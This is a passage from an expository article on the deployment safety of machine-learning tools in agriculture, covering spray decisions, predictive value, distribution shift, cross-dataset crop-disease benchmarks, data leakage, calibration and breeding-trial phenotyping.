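# Deployment safety of machine learning in crop protection and food supply decisions

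## How a model's output becomes a decision on the farm

Machine learning builds software from examples. To detect diseased leaves, developers fit a statistical model to thousands of labelled photographs rather than writing rules for what disease looks like, and the model then labels new photographs. In agriculture, such models identify crop diseases, tell weeds from crops, measure plants in breeding trials, map fields from satellite images, forecast harvests and grade grain. Deployment safety concerns which errors occur in ordinary use, what damage they do once people act on the model's output, and whether anyone notices in time to limit that damage.

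A person usually decides whether to act on a model's output. Many models reach farmers inside a decision support system, software that turns weather, images or field data into advice such as when to spray. Farmers can ignore the advice, and often do. *Overcoming Barriers to the Adoption of Decision Support Systems* (2025), which draws on a survey of 125 farmers, advisers, researchers and developers in 11 European countries, describes the systems as underused despite their proven benefits. Hughes and Burnett (2015), in *Integrating experience, evidence and expertise in the crop protection decision process*, call the farmer the "decision owner" and argue that diagnosis in crop protection means more than naming a disease, since the farmer needs to establish whether the crop requires treatment.

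On some machines, the human decision comes earlier. John Deere's See & Spray finds weeds with cameras along a sprayer's boom and opens individual nozzles above them while the sprayer travels at up to 15 miles per hour. The operator chooses the settings before spraying and cannot review each plant. According to John Deere (2025), customers used the system on more than five million acres in the 2025 season.

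### From tool to decision

| Tool | Decision | Who acts | When an error shows | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease identification | Whether and when to spray | Farmer or adviser | Days to weeks after a missed disease; perhaps never after a needless spray | Partly, if a later spray still works |
| Weed detection | Which patches get herbicide | Sprayer, on the operator's settings | Within weeks for surviving weeds; over several seasons for seed in the soil | A second pass kills some survivors; shed seed stays |
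| Phenotyping (measuring plant traits) | Which breeding lines go forward | Breeder | Years later for a poor line kept; probably never for a good line dropped | Only while the programme keeps seed and has a reason to look again |
| Crop maps and harvest forecasts | Trade, imports, food aid, insurance | Agencies, traders, insurers | At harvest, or when survey figures arrive | The publisher can revise a figure; completed trades stand |
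| Grain grading | The price of a load | Buyer or inspector | At once if the seller asks for a second test, otherwise seldom | Yes, while a sample of the load remains |

Missed disease is hard to correct. Fungicides sprayed on leaves work best before infection and generally cannot eliminate a pathogen already inside the plant, as the Crop Protection Network's *Fungicide Use in Field Crops Web Book* explains. The farmer therefore acts on a prediction. *The evidential basis of decision making in plant disease management* describes the aim as choosing the action with the best predicted outcome at the end of the season. Learning from mistakes is difficult because a farmer who sprayed will not find out how the same field would have fared without the spray.

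A sprayer setting that looks good after one season can let weeds build up over several. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, ran See & Spray for three years on soybean plots in Arkansas. At the machine's lowest detection setting, weed density rose from 867 plants per hectare to 2,870 in the second year and 11,300 in the third. It did not increase over the years at the highest setting or where the machine sprayed the whole plot. Yet Lovett (2025), in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, reports that the low setting saved herbicide and came with about four extra bushels of soybeans per acre, probably because the crop suffered less herbicide injury. A grower judging by one year's bills and yield would have had little reason to change the setting. John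 Deere's pricing does not help, because it charges by the unsprayed acre, and ground can go unsprayed because it is clean or because the cameras missed a weed.

Breeding has the longest delay. A genotype in a breeding trial is one candidate line or variety, and a programme discards nearly all of them. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, producing a new wheat cultivar takes at least 12 years and involves examining over 100,000 lines, with 25 left in year eight and one or two in year twelve. *Prediction of late blight severity in a large panel of potato genotypes*, which covers disease scoring from drone images, notes that programmes screening hundreds or thousands of genotypes often need a reliable ranking more than a precise measurement. An error that adds the same amount to every plot doesn't change the ranking, but one that affects only the dark-leaved lines can eliminate the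 best candidate, and the mistake will go undetected because the discarded line isn't grown again. *Evaluating UAV-based phenotyping strategies for Megathyrsus maximus*, a study of drone measurements in a forage grass, recommends that programmes validate the method before they use it to select lines.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a yes-or-no tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. A farmer who receives an alarm wants to know a third figure, the predictive value, which is the probability that the alarm is right. This probability depends on how common the disease is. The USDA Agricultural Research Service notes in its teaching material on disease forecasts that a test can have high sensitivity and specificity but a low predictive value.

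If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 fields, of which 5% are diseased, it flags 45 of the 50 diseased fields and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy fields and clears the other 855. Farmers therefore receive 140 alarms, of which 45 (32%) are correct. A "healthy" result is far more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 cleared fields (0.6%) are diseased.

Real tools can perform much worse than this. In *Are Bayesian approaches useful in plant pathology?*, Yuen and Mila reproduce results for a rule on eyespot, a disease of wheat stems, in 58 cases. The rule recommended treatment in 28 of the 41 cases that justified it and in 10 of the 17 that did not, for a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 41%. Its advice was hardly worth collecting because it barely changed the probability that treatment was justified. That probability was 71% before anyone consulted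 the rule, 74% after a recommendation to spray, and 65% after a recommendation to hold off.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) leaves this choice to the organisation that uses the system. In its insurance workflow, a first model screens plots and passes the suspicious ones to a second model, and the cut-off determines how many are passed on. At a cut-off of 0.6, 35% of healthy plots received an unnecessary second check. At 0.8, half of all plots skipped that check, but the system caught only 66% of the damaged ones, which the paper treats as unacceptable where insurance is at stake.

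The "sensitivity setting" on a spot sprayer is also a cut-off, but it differs from sensitivity as defined above. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* lists five settings on the John Deere system. The difference between settings can be large. Avent and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small pigweeds between soybean rows had an over 99% chance of being treated with whole-field spraying, compared with about 55% at the lowest setting.

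### When a spray pays

Farm advisers had a rule for weighing costs against damage long before machine learning. The economic injury level is the pest density at which control just pays for itself. The University of Florida gives the formula as

EIL = C / (V × D × I × K)

where C is the cost of control, V the market value of the crop, D the damage per unit of injury, I the injury per pest and K the share of the injury that treatment prevents. farmdoc daily (2018), a farm economics publication from Illinois, works through a case with beetles on apple trees. Treatment costs $20 a tree and prevents 90% of the damage, each beetle found stands for five injured apples, each injured apple loses half a pound, and a pound sells for $1.50. The level comes out at 5.9 beetles per tree. Since waiting for that number means acting too late, advisers work with a lower trigger, the economic threshold, which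 Myers (2026), in *IPM Threshold Guide for Agronomic Field Crops*, defines as the pest activity at which they suggest action "to prevent economic injury".

A disease model supplies a probability where the beetle count used to be, but the balance is the same. Spraying pays when

probability of disease × loss × treatment efficacy > cost of treatment.

Suppose disease would cost 400 per hectare in any currency, a spray prevents 80% of that loss, and spraying costs 40. The threshold for spraying is a disease risk of 40 / (400 × 0.8), or 12.5%. Without the tool, the 5% background risk is below this threshold, so the farmer doesn't spray. After an alarm, the risk is 32% and the expected saving is about 103 per hectare. This is well above the cost of spraying, so spraying pays even though about two in three alarms are false.

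Yuen (2006), in *Deriving Decision Rules*, reports that for extremely rare or extremely common pests, a predictor needs very high sensitivity and specificity before many people will accept it. Yuen and Mila question whether a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would help when the risk is 10%, since a positive prediction raises that risk only to 50%. If the farmer sprays whenever the risk exceeds 12.5%, the tool clearly helps, because a positive prediction changes the decision from not spraying to spraying. It might not help if treatment is expensive and the potential loss is modest, because the threshold for spraying could then be above 50%.

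In *Financial Benefit of Using Crop Protection Decision Rules Over Systematic Spraying Strategies*, Fabre, Plantegenest and Yuen (2007) calculated, for several crops and pests, the share of fields needing treatment above which spraying every field costs less than spraying none. This break-even point was 19% for a virus of barley, 21% for a sunflower disease and 23% for frit fly in oats, but 33% to 36% for stem rot in oilseed rape and 35% for aphids in wheat. An alarm that is right 32% of the time would justify spraying in the first three cases and fall just short in the other two. Fabre and colleagues also found that decision rules of typical accuracy rarely saved more than 30% over the better of the two blanket policies, so a tool has fairly little margin to lose before it stops being useful.

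The rule covers only one farm's finances in one season. Hughes and Burnett point out that spraying also selects for fungicide-resistant pathogens, a long-term harm that all growers share and that each may regard as negligible in their own case. False alarms therefore do more harm than the formula accounts for.

### When the farm differs from the training data

Each of these figures comes from a particular set of fields, and the next farm may not resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a model and the data it receives in use. It comes in three forms, which affect the decision differently.

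Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look while their meaning stays the same. For example, a new camera may make leaves look yellower, or the soil behind them may be darker. Disease-recognition models have lost much of their accuracy on photographs from unfamiliar sources. Similar changes affect sprayer sensors. Washington State University (2025) tested the Weed-IT sensor in a field of standing wheat stubble with no weeds, and it triggered at least 10% more often on the high setting than on the low one. The results also varied with sunlight and the direction of travel along the stubble.

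Label shift is a change in how common each class is, as in a year with more disease. If diseased and healthy plants look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the predictive value changes. If 30% of the 1,000 fields are diseased instead of 5%, an alarm from the same tool is right 79% of the time. A background risk of 30% is also above the 12.5% threshold, so the farmer's sensible default is now to spray unless the tool finds no disease in the field.

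Concept shift is a change in what a given input means. A new strain of a pathogen may cause familiar symptoms but resist the usual fungicide, so a photograph that once justified spraying no longer does. If the fungicide's efficacy drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the threshold for spraying rises to 33%, and spraying on the 32% alarm from the first example is no longer worth the cost. The model can still name the disease correctly, but the advice to spray is wrong.

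### A loss of sensitivity that changes nothing for the user

In the year with 5% disease, a covariate shift, such as a new variety with fainter lesions, could cut sensitivity from 90% to 50% while specificity stays at 90%. The model would then miss 25 diseased fields instead of 5. It would classify 880 fields as healthy, and each would have a 2.8% risk of disease, still far below the 12.5% threshold for spraying. Even a farmer who knew about the fault would have no reason to spray one of these fields. Alarms would be right 21% of the time, which is above the threshold, so they would still be worth acting on.

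The table compares this tool with three others, counting spray costs and crop losses on one-hectare fields. It also includes macro-F1, which developers often report. The F1 score for each class is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a rare disease counts as much as the healthy majority.

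| Tool | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Missed fields | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 90% | 0.71 | 5 | 95 | 11,200 |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 90% | 88% | 0.61 | 25 | 95 | 16,800 |
| Sensitivity 98%, specificity 80% | 81% | 0.61 | 1 | 190 | 13,880 |
| "Healthy" for every field | 95% | 0.49 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |

Accuracy alone does not measure safety. The most accurate tool in the table is useless, and a fivefold rise in missed fields lowers the second tool's accuracy by only two percentage points. Macro-F1 identifies the useless tool but scores the second and third equally, although one costs its users a fifth more than the other. This is because macro-F1 does not account for the relative costs of a missed field and a wasted spray.

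The weakened tool becomes more dangerous when the shifts happen together. In a year with 30% disease and sensitivity at 50%, a field that the tool calls healthy has a 19% chance of being diseased, and the farmer ought to spray it. But the screen shows the same word as before, and a farmer who relies on the 90% sensitivity from the original tests would put the risk at under 5% and not spray.

Experience would not correct this quickly either. On a farm with ten fields and a 5% disease rate, the sound tool misses a diseased field about once in 20 years and the weakened one about once in four, so a single bad season looks like bad luck with either tool. Pooled records from many farms could reveal the difference within a season, provided someone inspects the fields the tool has cleared. If those farms share the model and the fault reaches all of them in the same year, their losses also add up.

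## Tests of disease recognition on images from other sources

Most published accuracy figures for disease recognition are based on a single collection of photographs. Developers set some of the pictures aside at random, train a model on the rest, and count how often it identifies the disease correctly in the pictures set aside. A cross-dataset test uses pictures from a different collection, which usually means other cameras, backgrounds and plants. The gap between the two scores is a rough estimate of how much accuracy would fall because of distribution shift for a farmer whose leaves look unlike the developer's.

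In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained convolutional networks, which detect small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones. The training pictures came from PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds. Their best network identified the correct combination of crop and condition, out of 38, in 99.35% of the PlantVillage pictures held back from training. They then gathered 121 photographs from online sources such as agricultural extension services. On these, a network trained on PlantVillage leaves with the background removed was right 31.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.9% when the network also received the name of the crop, which growers already know. Mohanty and colleagues expected that a larger and more varied set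 of pictures would be enough to improve accuracy substantially. Researchers can now test this with collections that are much larger and more varied.

### Laboratory and field photographs

In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) merged twelve public datasets into one of 111,307 images, covering 16 crops and 65 crop–disease pairs (a healthy crop counts as a pair). They labeled each image as a laboratory or field photograph, then trained and tested seven models on a more balanced subset of 28,482 images. Two of the models are convolutional networks, and five are vision-language models that had already been trained on large numbers of images paired with text.

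The table gives the lowest and highest macro-F1 in each group, out of 100.

| Training pictures | Convolutional, laboratory test | Convolutional, field test | Vision-language, laboratory test | Vision-language, field test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 96.7–97.5 | 4.3–6.3 | 88.8–95.8 | 11.0–24.6 |
| Field only | 12.8–13.4 | 73.2–78.8 | 10.6–20.7 | 67.3–77.0 |
| Both | 97.1–97.2 | 69.9–74.6 | 92.0–95.6 | 68.7–78.4 |

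Random guessing scores 1.9, so a convolutional network trained on laboratory pictures is almost useless in the field. The vision-language models do better, but a score of 24.6 is also too low for farmers to rely on.

Part of this collapse occurs because the dataset's sources cover different diseases. For example, the only laboratory source for rice covers four conditions, while one of the field sources covers ten. A model trained only on laboratory pictures may therefore be tested on diseases that were missing from its training data, which it can't identify. The same problem affects models trained on field pictures and tested on laboratory ones.

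A narrower comparison in *AgriPath* gives a fairer measure of the gap between laboratory and field scores. In 12 classes with similar numbers of laboratory and field pictures, three models representing the different designs scored 93 to 94 on laboratory pictures and 79 to 82 on field pictures. In eight classes with mostly laboratory pictures, the field scores were 72 to 77. These figures are rough, because no class had more than 23 field pictures in the test. They suggest that field pictures are harder even for a model trained on many of them, and that a shortage of field examples lowers scores on them further.

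Adding laboratory pictures to the field pictures did not reliably make up for that shortage. It lowered the field scores of both convolutional networks, from 73.2 to 69.9 and from 78.8 to 74.6, and of two vision-language models. It raised the field scores of the other three models, which write their answers as text.

Models that write their answers as text make additional kinds of errors. Some named plants that don't exist, such as "icelandic raspberry", and 39.7% of the unusable answers were blank. Scores also depend heavily on the question format. Before any training on crop pictures, the largest model scored 66.9 when it chose among four possible answers and 10.6 when it had the full list of 65. The full list is closer to real use, because a farmer's photograph doesn't come with four possible answers. That model has fewer than nine billion parameters, and the leading commercial models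 of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Pooling collections from several countries

In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) combined six public collections from the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania into MLD, a benchmark of 167,427 pictures of 18 crops. The collections include PlantVillage and the much smaller PlantDoc, whose 2,569 pictures have cluttered backgrounds and uneven lighting. The scores below are macro-F1 for a network that first identifies the crop and then chooses among that crop's diseases.

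| Training pictures | PlantVillage test | PlantDoc test |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99.07 | 12.88 |
| PlantDoc | 34.08 | 58.09 |
| All six collections | 98.87 | 39.64 |

The network trained on PlantVillage often misidentified the crop in images from other sources. Its score for this task fell from 99.67 to 24.11, and an error here leads to the wrong list of possible diseases. An app that asks the farmer which crop is growing would avoid these particular errors.

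Nalwanga and colleagues present the rise from 12.88 to 39.64 as a partial recovery across regions, and they conclude that data coverage and diversity limit progress more than model design does. The rise is weaker evidence for diversity than it appears, because the pool contains 80% of the PlantDoc pictures, so PlantDoc is no longer an unfamiliar source. A network trained on those PlantDoc pictures alone scores 58.09, so the other five collections seem to have lowered the score on this test. One likely reason is that PlantDoc supplies only about 1.5% of the pool. The pooled network also has more crops and diseases to choose from. Finding out whether diversity helps on a new source would require training on five collections and testing on the sixth.

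The benchmark can't isolate the effect of region either. PlantVillage is listed as American and has laboratory pictures, while PlantDoc is listed as Indian and has cluttered ones, so moving from one to the other changes the country, the camera and the background at once. Even the country is doubtful, because *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) describes PlantDoc as a source of field and internet pictures, so some of the plants may have grown far from India. Corn appears in five of the six collections, and the pooled network's score for corn diseases ranges from 36.3 on PlantDoc to 64.6 on PlantVillage. Nalwanga and colleagues attribute this range to imaging conditions, but the mix of corn diseases in each collection could also contribute.

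### Three collections of rice leaves from one country

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, used three Bangladeshi collections of rice leaf pictures, 5,419 in total. One was taken in an indoor studio against a white background and the other two in fields. Paul trained three convolutional networks on each collection and tested them on the other two. Mean macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.719 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 0.436 when they came from different ones.

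These averages come from different tasks. Within a collection, the networks had to distinguish all its classes. Across collections, Paul could use only the two or three classes that both had in common. If the classes are evenly mixed, guessing scores 0.5 on a two-class task and 0.33 on a three-class task, or about 0.44 averaged over the six pairings. The networks therefore did no better than chance on the unfamiliar collections, even though the task was easier. Scores varied between pairings. Networks trained on one of the field collections scored 0.60 on the studio pictures, while networks trained on the studio pictures scored 0.37 on that field collection.

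Paul then tried several remedies. The most consistent gain in the study came from augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random so that a network relies less on any particular appearance. Paul flipped and rotated the pictures and changed their colours. This raised the mean from 0.436 to 0.506 and helped in 15 of 18 comparisons, but the networks were still only slightly above chance. The paper's general training procedure lists the same alterations, so it is unclear how much augmentation the baseline networks had already received.

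Removing the background with a segmentation program raised performance by 0.066 on average (p = 0.062), and a simpler colour-based method raised it by 0.040. Either gain could be due to chance. Training on two collections and testing on the third, a design the MLD benchmark lacks, did not restore performance.

Using a transformer instead of a convolutional network did not solve the problem. Paul tested DINOv2, a transformer that learned visual features from unlabelled pictures (self-supervised learning), leaving it unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its output. It scored 0.721 within collections and 0.451 across them, almost the same as the convolutional networks.

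### Why adjusting to the new pictures can backfire

Adaptive batch normalisation made performance worse in most cases. It lowered the mean score of ResNet50, the deepest network, by 0.119, and ResNet50 did worse in all six pairings. The mean score fell by 0.060 for EfficientNet-B0 and rose by 0.013 for MobileNetV2.

Many convolutional networks include batch normalisation, a step that rescales each internal signal using that signal's average and spread in the training pictures. Adaptive batch normalisation recalculates the average and spread from the new pictures, which don't need labels. If a new camera makes every leaf look yellower, the recalculation subtracts the extra yellow.

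Problems arise when the mix of diseases also changes, which is called label shift. Suppose a signal for yellowing equals 1 for leaves with tungro, a viral disease that discolours rice, and 0 for leaves with brown spot. If half the training leaves have tungro, the signal's average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Rescaling then puts tungro leaves at +1 and brown-spot leaves at −1, equally far from a cut-off at 0.

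Now suppose that 90% of the leaves in the new collection have tungro. The average becomes 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, so tungro leaves score +0.33 and brown-spot leaves −3. Most of the collection lies close to the cut-off, and ordinary variation between leaves will move some of them across it. The method corrects for a higher average whether it comes from a yellower camera or from more tungro in the field.

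Paul found that the harm tended to grow with the difference in class mix, with a rank correlation of 0.62. This is suggestive at best, because the 18 results come from only six pairings of three collections. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about any tool that adjusts itself to each farm's pictures. The adjustment would be most misleading during an outbreak, when nearly every photographed leaf is diseased.

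### Leakage between training and test pictures

High scores within a single collection can also be inflated by leakage. If a farmer takes twenty pictures of the same row of plants, a random split will put some in training and some in the test, so the test pictures are not really new. Mohanty and colleagues guarded against the most obvious form of this. They had records of which pictures showed the same leaf for 41,112 of their 54,306 images, and they kept those pictures on the same side of the split. However, pictures of different leaves can still share a camera, background and lighting.

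A Japanese study by Shibuya and colleagues, described by Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025) in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, analysed more than 220,000 pictures, all taken in real fields. Macro-F1 was between 98.2 and 99.5 when training and test pictures came from the same fields, but between 49.6 and 87.6 on fields that had supplied no training pictures. The gap between laboratory and field therefore can't fully explain the losses in other studies, because differences between fields can cause large losses too.

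Public collections also contain copies, because compilers borrow from each other. Ahmed and Abbas audited 117,546 pictures already divided into training, validation and test folders. They found 3,233 duplicate relationships across these folders, 2,876 of them involving exact copies. They replaced this division with one that keeps each known group of duplicates on one side. Mooraj and colleagues also found and corrected overlap between their training and test pictures, in under 6.5% of cases.

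Even after copies are removed, a dataset can contain other clues that let a model pick the right class without recognising the disease. Ahmed and Abbas tested for these by training simple classifiers on information that should be of little use for identifying disease. The task had 120 classes, so random guessing would score 0.83%, and always naming the largest class would score about 4%. A classifier that received only technical metadata about the picture files reached 20.6%. One that used only borders and framing reached 23.7%, and one that used pictures shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels reached 30.6%. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, because many class names include a crop, which a blurred patch of colour can help to identify, and some diseases change the colour of a whole leaf. But a picture's border and file properties contain no information about its lesions, so a model that uses them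 will lose that help on photos from a farmer's own phone.

Sensor data can leak the disease label in a less obvious way. Some developers combine photographs with readings such as greenhouse humidity or soil chemistry and report that this improves accuracy. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, examined two Korean datasets of this kind, where a session is one farm or greenhouse on one day. One dataset has 5,767 pictures but only 780 distinct series of sensor readings. Of the series shared by several pictures, 98.4% go with a single disease. A model can therefore learn which disease goes with which series without learning how humidity relates to infection.

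Kang tested this explanation on a published study by Lee and colleagues, who had reported a macro-F1 of 0.878 from pictures alone and 0.904 with sensor readings added. A classifier given only the date and time of each picture scored 0.910 on the same test set. Of the test pictures, 91.9% shared their sensor series with a training picture, and 31.5% were also in the training set.

For the other dataset, Kang also trained models on pictures alone. The models scored 0.823 on a random split and 0.762 when tested on dates absent from training. On unseen farms the score fell to 0.323, but this is a poor measure of the effect of new farms alone, because only 35% of the test pictures showed a combination of crop, plant part and disease that also occurred in the training data.

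### Adapting a model with a few local pictures

A few labelled pictures from a new field should help if the trouble is that the field looks different. Nogami and colleagues tested this with 223,073 pictures of cucumbers, tomatoes and aubergines from 23 fields. They trained the model on some fields and tested it on others, or on a different season for the few diseases where separate fields were not available. Without local pictures, performance varied widely between diseases. The model scored 95.4 for powdery mildew on tomatoes, but 3.6 for tomato mosaic virus and 1.7 for bacterial spot on cucumbers.

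They then took ten labelled pictures of each condition from the test fields, excluded them from the test, and used them in three ways. The simplest was to mix them into the training set. The second was to train on the old fields first and then retrain only the network's final layer on the local pictures. The third, their own method, trains the network to place pictures of the same disease close together in its internal representation. It repeatedly compares a training picture with one example of each disease, and draws that example from the ten local pictures 70% of the time. The table gives the average F1 score for each crop.

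| Crop | No local pictures | Mixed into training | Final layer retrained | Nogami and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 47.7 | 64.9 | 68.4 | 77.2 |
| Tomato | 61.5 | 72.1 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Aubergine | 75.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

Most of the gain comes from having local pictures. For tomatoes and aubergines, the new method scores about one point higher than retraining the final layer, which any developer can do. Tomato mosaic virus remained hard to recognise, scoring 27.1 with the new method and 42.4 with the retrained layer.

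A company entering a new region could probably collect ten pictures per disease easily, but a single farm would find it harder. The farmer would need confirmed examples of all ten cucumber diseases, including those that have not yet reached the farm, for which an early warning would be most useful. The test pictures also came from the same fields as the local examples, so the scores measure how well the model works in fields it was adapted to. A neighbour's field, or the same field after a change of variety, might need its own examples.

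Abraham, Adeniyi and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Bridging the Domain Gap*, using 1,742 photographs taken around Ibadan in Nigeria, where models that did well on benchmarks had failed because of dust, glare and bare soil. A two-step training procedure raised accuracy from 34.69% to 97.96% for tomatoes and from 52.42% to 98.39% for cassava. These percentages are consistent with test sets as small as 49 tomato and 124 cassava pictures. If the test and training pictures came from the same farm visits, scores near 98% would be expected given the Japanese results, and they may not hold on other farms.

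### Models that decline to answer

A model that does badly on unfamiliar pictures would cause less harm if it declined to answer when unsure. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, so a developer can set a threshold and have the app refer anything below it to an adviser. This could be useful in cases like one reported by Mooraj and colleagues, in which a model shown a blighted potato leaf gave 45% to late blight and 42% to early blight. The two diseases need different treatment, and an app that reported only the top answer would not have shown that the model rated them almost equally likely.

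Confidence thresholds, below which a model gives no answer, work well on pictures like those it was trained on. Ahmed and Abbas chose a threshold that would let their phone-sized model answer 95% of the validation pictures. On the test pictures, it answered 94.8% and was right on 99.67% of those, compared with 98.46% when it answered everything. It left about 850 of the 16,363 pictures unanswered and avoided roughly 200 of its 252 errors. However, 18 errors had a stated confidence above 99%. Ahmed and Abbas do not propose the threshold for use on farms, since all these pictures came from the same pool as the training data.

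A network's confidence becomes less trustworthy when the images come from a new source. Ergün, Okumus and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence and uncertainty aware deep learning for reliable grape leaf disease diagnosis*, trained networks to separate healthy from diseased grape leaves. Accuracy was about 99.6% on held-back parts of the training collection. On 500 new pictures from vineyards in Türkiye's Black Sea region, the better network scored 73.8%, while calling every leaf healthy would have scored 60%. Even 73.8% may overstate the network's accuracy, because the researchers had left out ambiguous leaves.

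The network's confidence had fallen less than its accuracy. Ergün and colleagues measured the mismatch with expected calibration error, which groups the answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. The error was 0.287, or about 29 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fixed number before converting them into probabilities, reduced the error to 0.038. The researchers chose that number using pictures from the training collection.

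This result is surprisingly good, given that the correction was fitted to pictures on which the network was almost always right. The same number might not suit another vineyard.

Temperature scaling also leaves every answer unchanged. With only two possible answers, it preserves the order of the pictures from most to least certain, so an app that declined to classify the least certain fifth of leaves would decline the same ones with or without the correction. The correction makes the probabilities more accurate, so that a farmer who should spray above a disease risk of 12.5%, as in the earlier worked example, can compare them with that threshold. The comparison is valid only while disease is about as common as it was in the test, where 40% of the leaves were diseased. In a vineyard with 5% disease, the corrected network would again overstate the risk.

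### From the right label to the right treatment

Even if a model identified every disease correctly in images from other sources, that would not be enough to decide whether to spray. A photograph can show a disease only once symptoms have appeared, which may be too late for a fungicide to save the plant, although spraying could still protect its neighbours. The model's diagnosis also doesn't include how far the disease has spread or how much yield is at stake.

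Mooraj and colleagues balanced the classes in their test sets so that rare diseases would count. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means a farmer cannot use the scores to judge how likely a diagnosis is to be correct. These benchmarks also have no minimum score for use, whereas officials set one for some instruments that grade grain. Trials on working farms are needed to show whether a tool reduces spraying or protects yields.

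The effect of region also remains unmeasured. *AgriPath* does not include region, climate or season, and in the MLD benchmark the country changes together with the camera and the background. To separate these effects, researchers could use the same phones and instructions in several regions, and also photograph one field with several phones. The developer would need local examples of varieties and symptoms if accuracy fell only between regions. If it fell only between phones, pictures from a wider range of cameras might be enough, and the developer could collect them in a single field.

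## Breeding trials: measuring unfamiliar varieties, places and years

In each cycle of plant breeding, breeders cross parents, grow hundreds or thousands of new genotypes, and keep a few as parents for the next cycle. A model trained on photographs from one cycle then has to measure plants that did not exist when its developers labelled those photographs. Breeders also test their candidates at several sites and in several years, so the surroundings change too.

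A drone or rover photographs every plot, a network finds the pods or wheat heads in each picture, and software counts them. The programme averages each genotype's counts over its plots, corrects for differences across the field, ranks the genotypes, and selects those near the top to go forward. It may also use the same measurements to train a genomic prediction model, which estimates a line's merit from its DNA, even if nobody has grown it yet.

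Wheat researchers were among the first to build a large test for such detectors. *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset* (David, Madec and colleagues, 2020) presented 4,700 pictures from several countries, with 190,000 labelled heads from many genotypes and growth stages. *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021) added more varied pictures. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, uses an expanded version that covers 12 countries, with training and test pictures from different countries. The pictures also differ in growth stage, lighting and sensor, so a lower score on the test countries could be caused by differences in the wheat, the weather or the camera.

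### Cowpea in new years, places and genotypes

In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026) kept the camera the same and drove one type of rover over cowpea trials at Davis and Kearney, two research sites in California, in 2022 and 2023. The trials included 168 lines from a population that breeders had made by repeatedly intercrossing several parents. Plant breeding experts marked 6,926 flowers in 992 images and 4,998 pods in 596 images. The researchers trained the same detection network, YOLOv11x, on different parts of this collection and tested it on the rest.

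The scores below are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A network scores higher when it finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections. A detection counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the one drawn by hand.

| New in the test | Training → test | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both sites and years | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Genotypes | Both sites and years | 74.6 | 64.0 |
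| Year | 2022 → 2023 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| Year | 2023 → 2022 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Site | Davis → Kearney | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| Site | Kearney → Davis | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Year and genotypes | 2022 → 2023 | 58.6 | 48.4 |
| Year and genotypes | 2023 → 2022 | 63.1 | 45.9 |
| Site and genotypes | Davis → Kearney | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Site and genotypes | Kearney → Davis | 60.8 | 45.0 |

New genotypes alone lowered the score by less than two points, while a new year lowered it by 11 to 15 and a new site by 9 to 25. When the year or site was already new, adding new genotypes lowered the score by a further one to seven points in seven of eight comparisons. Some of these differences could be noise, since repeated runs of one flower test had a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

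The small loss for new genotypes is encouraging, but those genotypes came from the same crosses as the training plants. A cycle with new parents could bring leaf shapes or pod colours that were absent from the training pictures. The losses for new years and sites may be somewhat overstated, because a network trained on one site or year also had fewer training pictures. The researchers did not test a new site and a new year together, as a programme would need to do if it opened a new station next season. They also chose pictures with visible flowers or pods, so the scores provide little evidence about false detections on lines that have hardly any.

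Breeders need to know whether such a network counts too many flowers or too few. At Kearney, the network trained at Davis found 58% of the flowers, compared with 72% in the test where nothing was new, and about 78% of its detections were real. The network trained at Kearney found 73% of the flowers at Davis, but only 68% of its detections were real. Dividing the percentage of flowers found by the percentage of detections that were real gives the number of detections per real flower, which is roughly 0.74 at Kearney and 1.07 at Davis, against 0.88 when nothing was new. A breeder who compared counts between the sites could therefore see a difference in flowering that was not real. Within one site, the ranking of lines would still be correct if the network undercounted every line by the same proportion. The study scores whole test sets rather than individual lines, so it does not show whether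 that happened.

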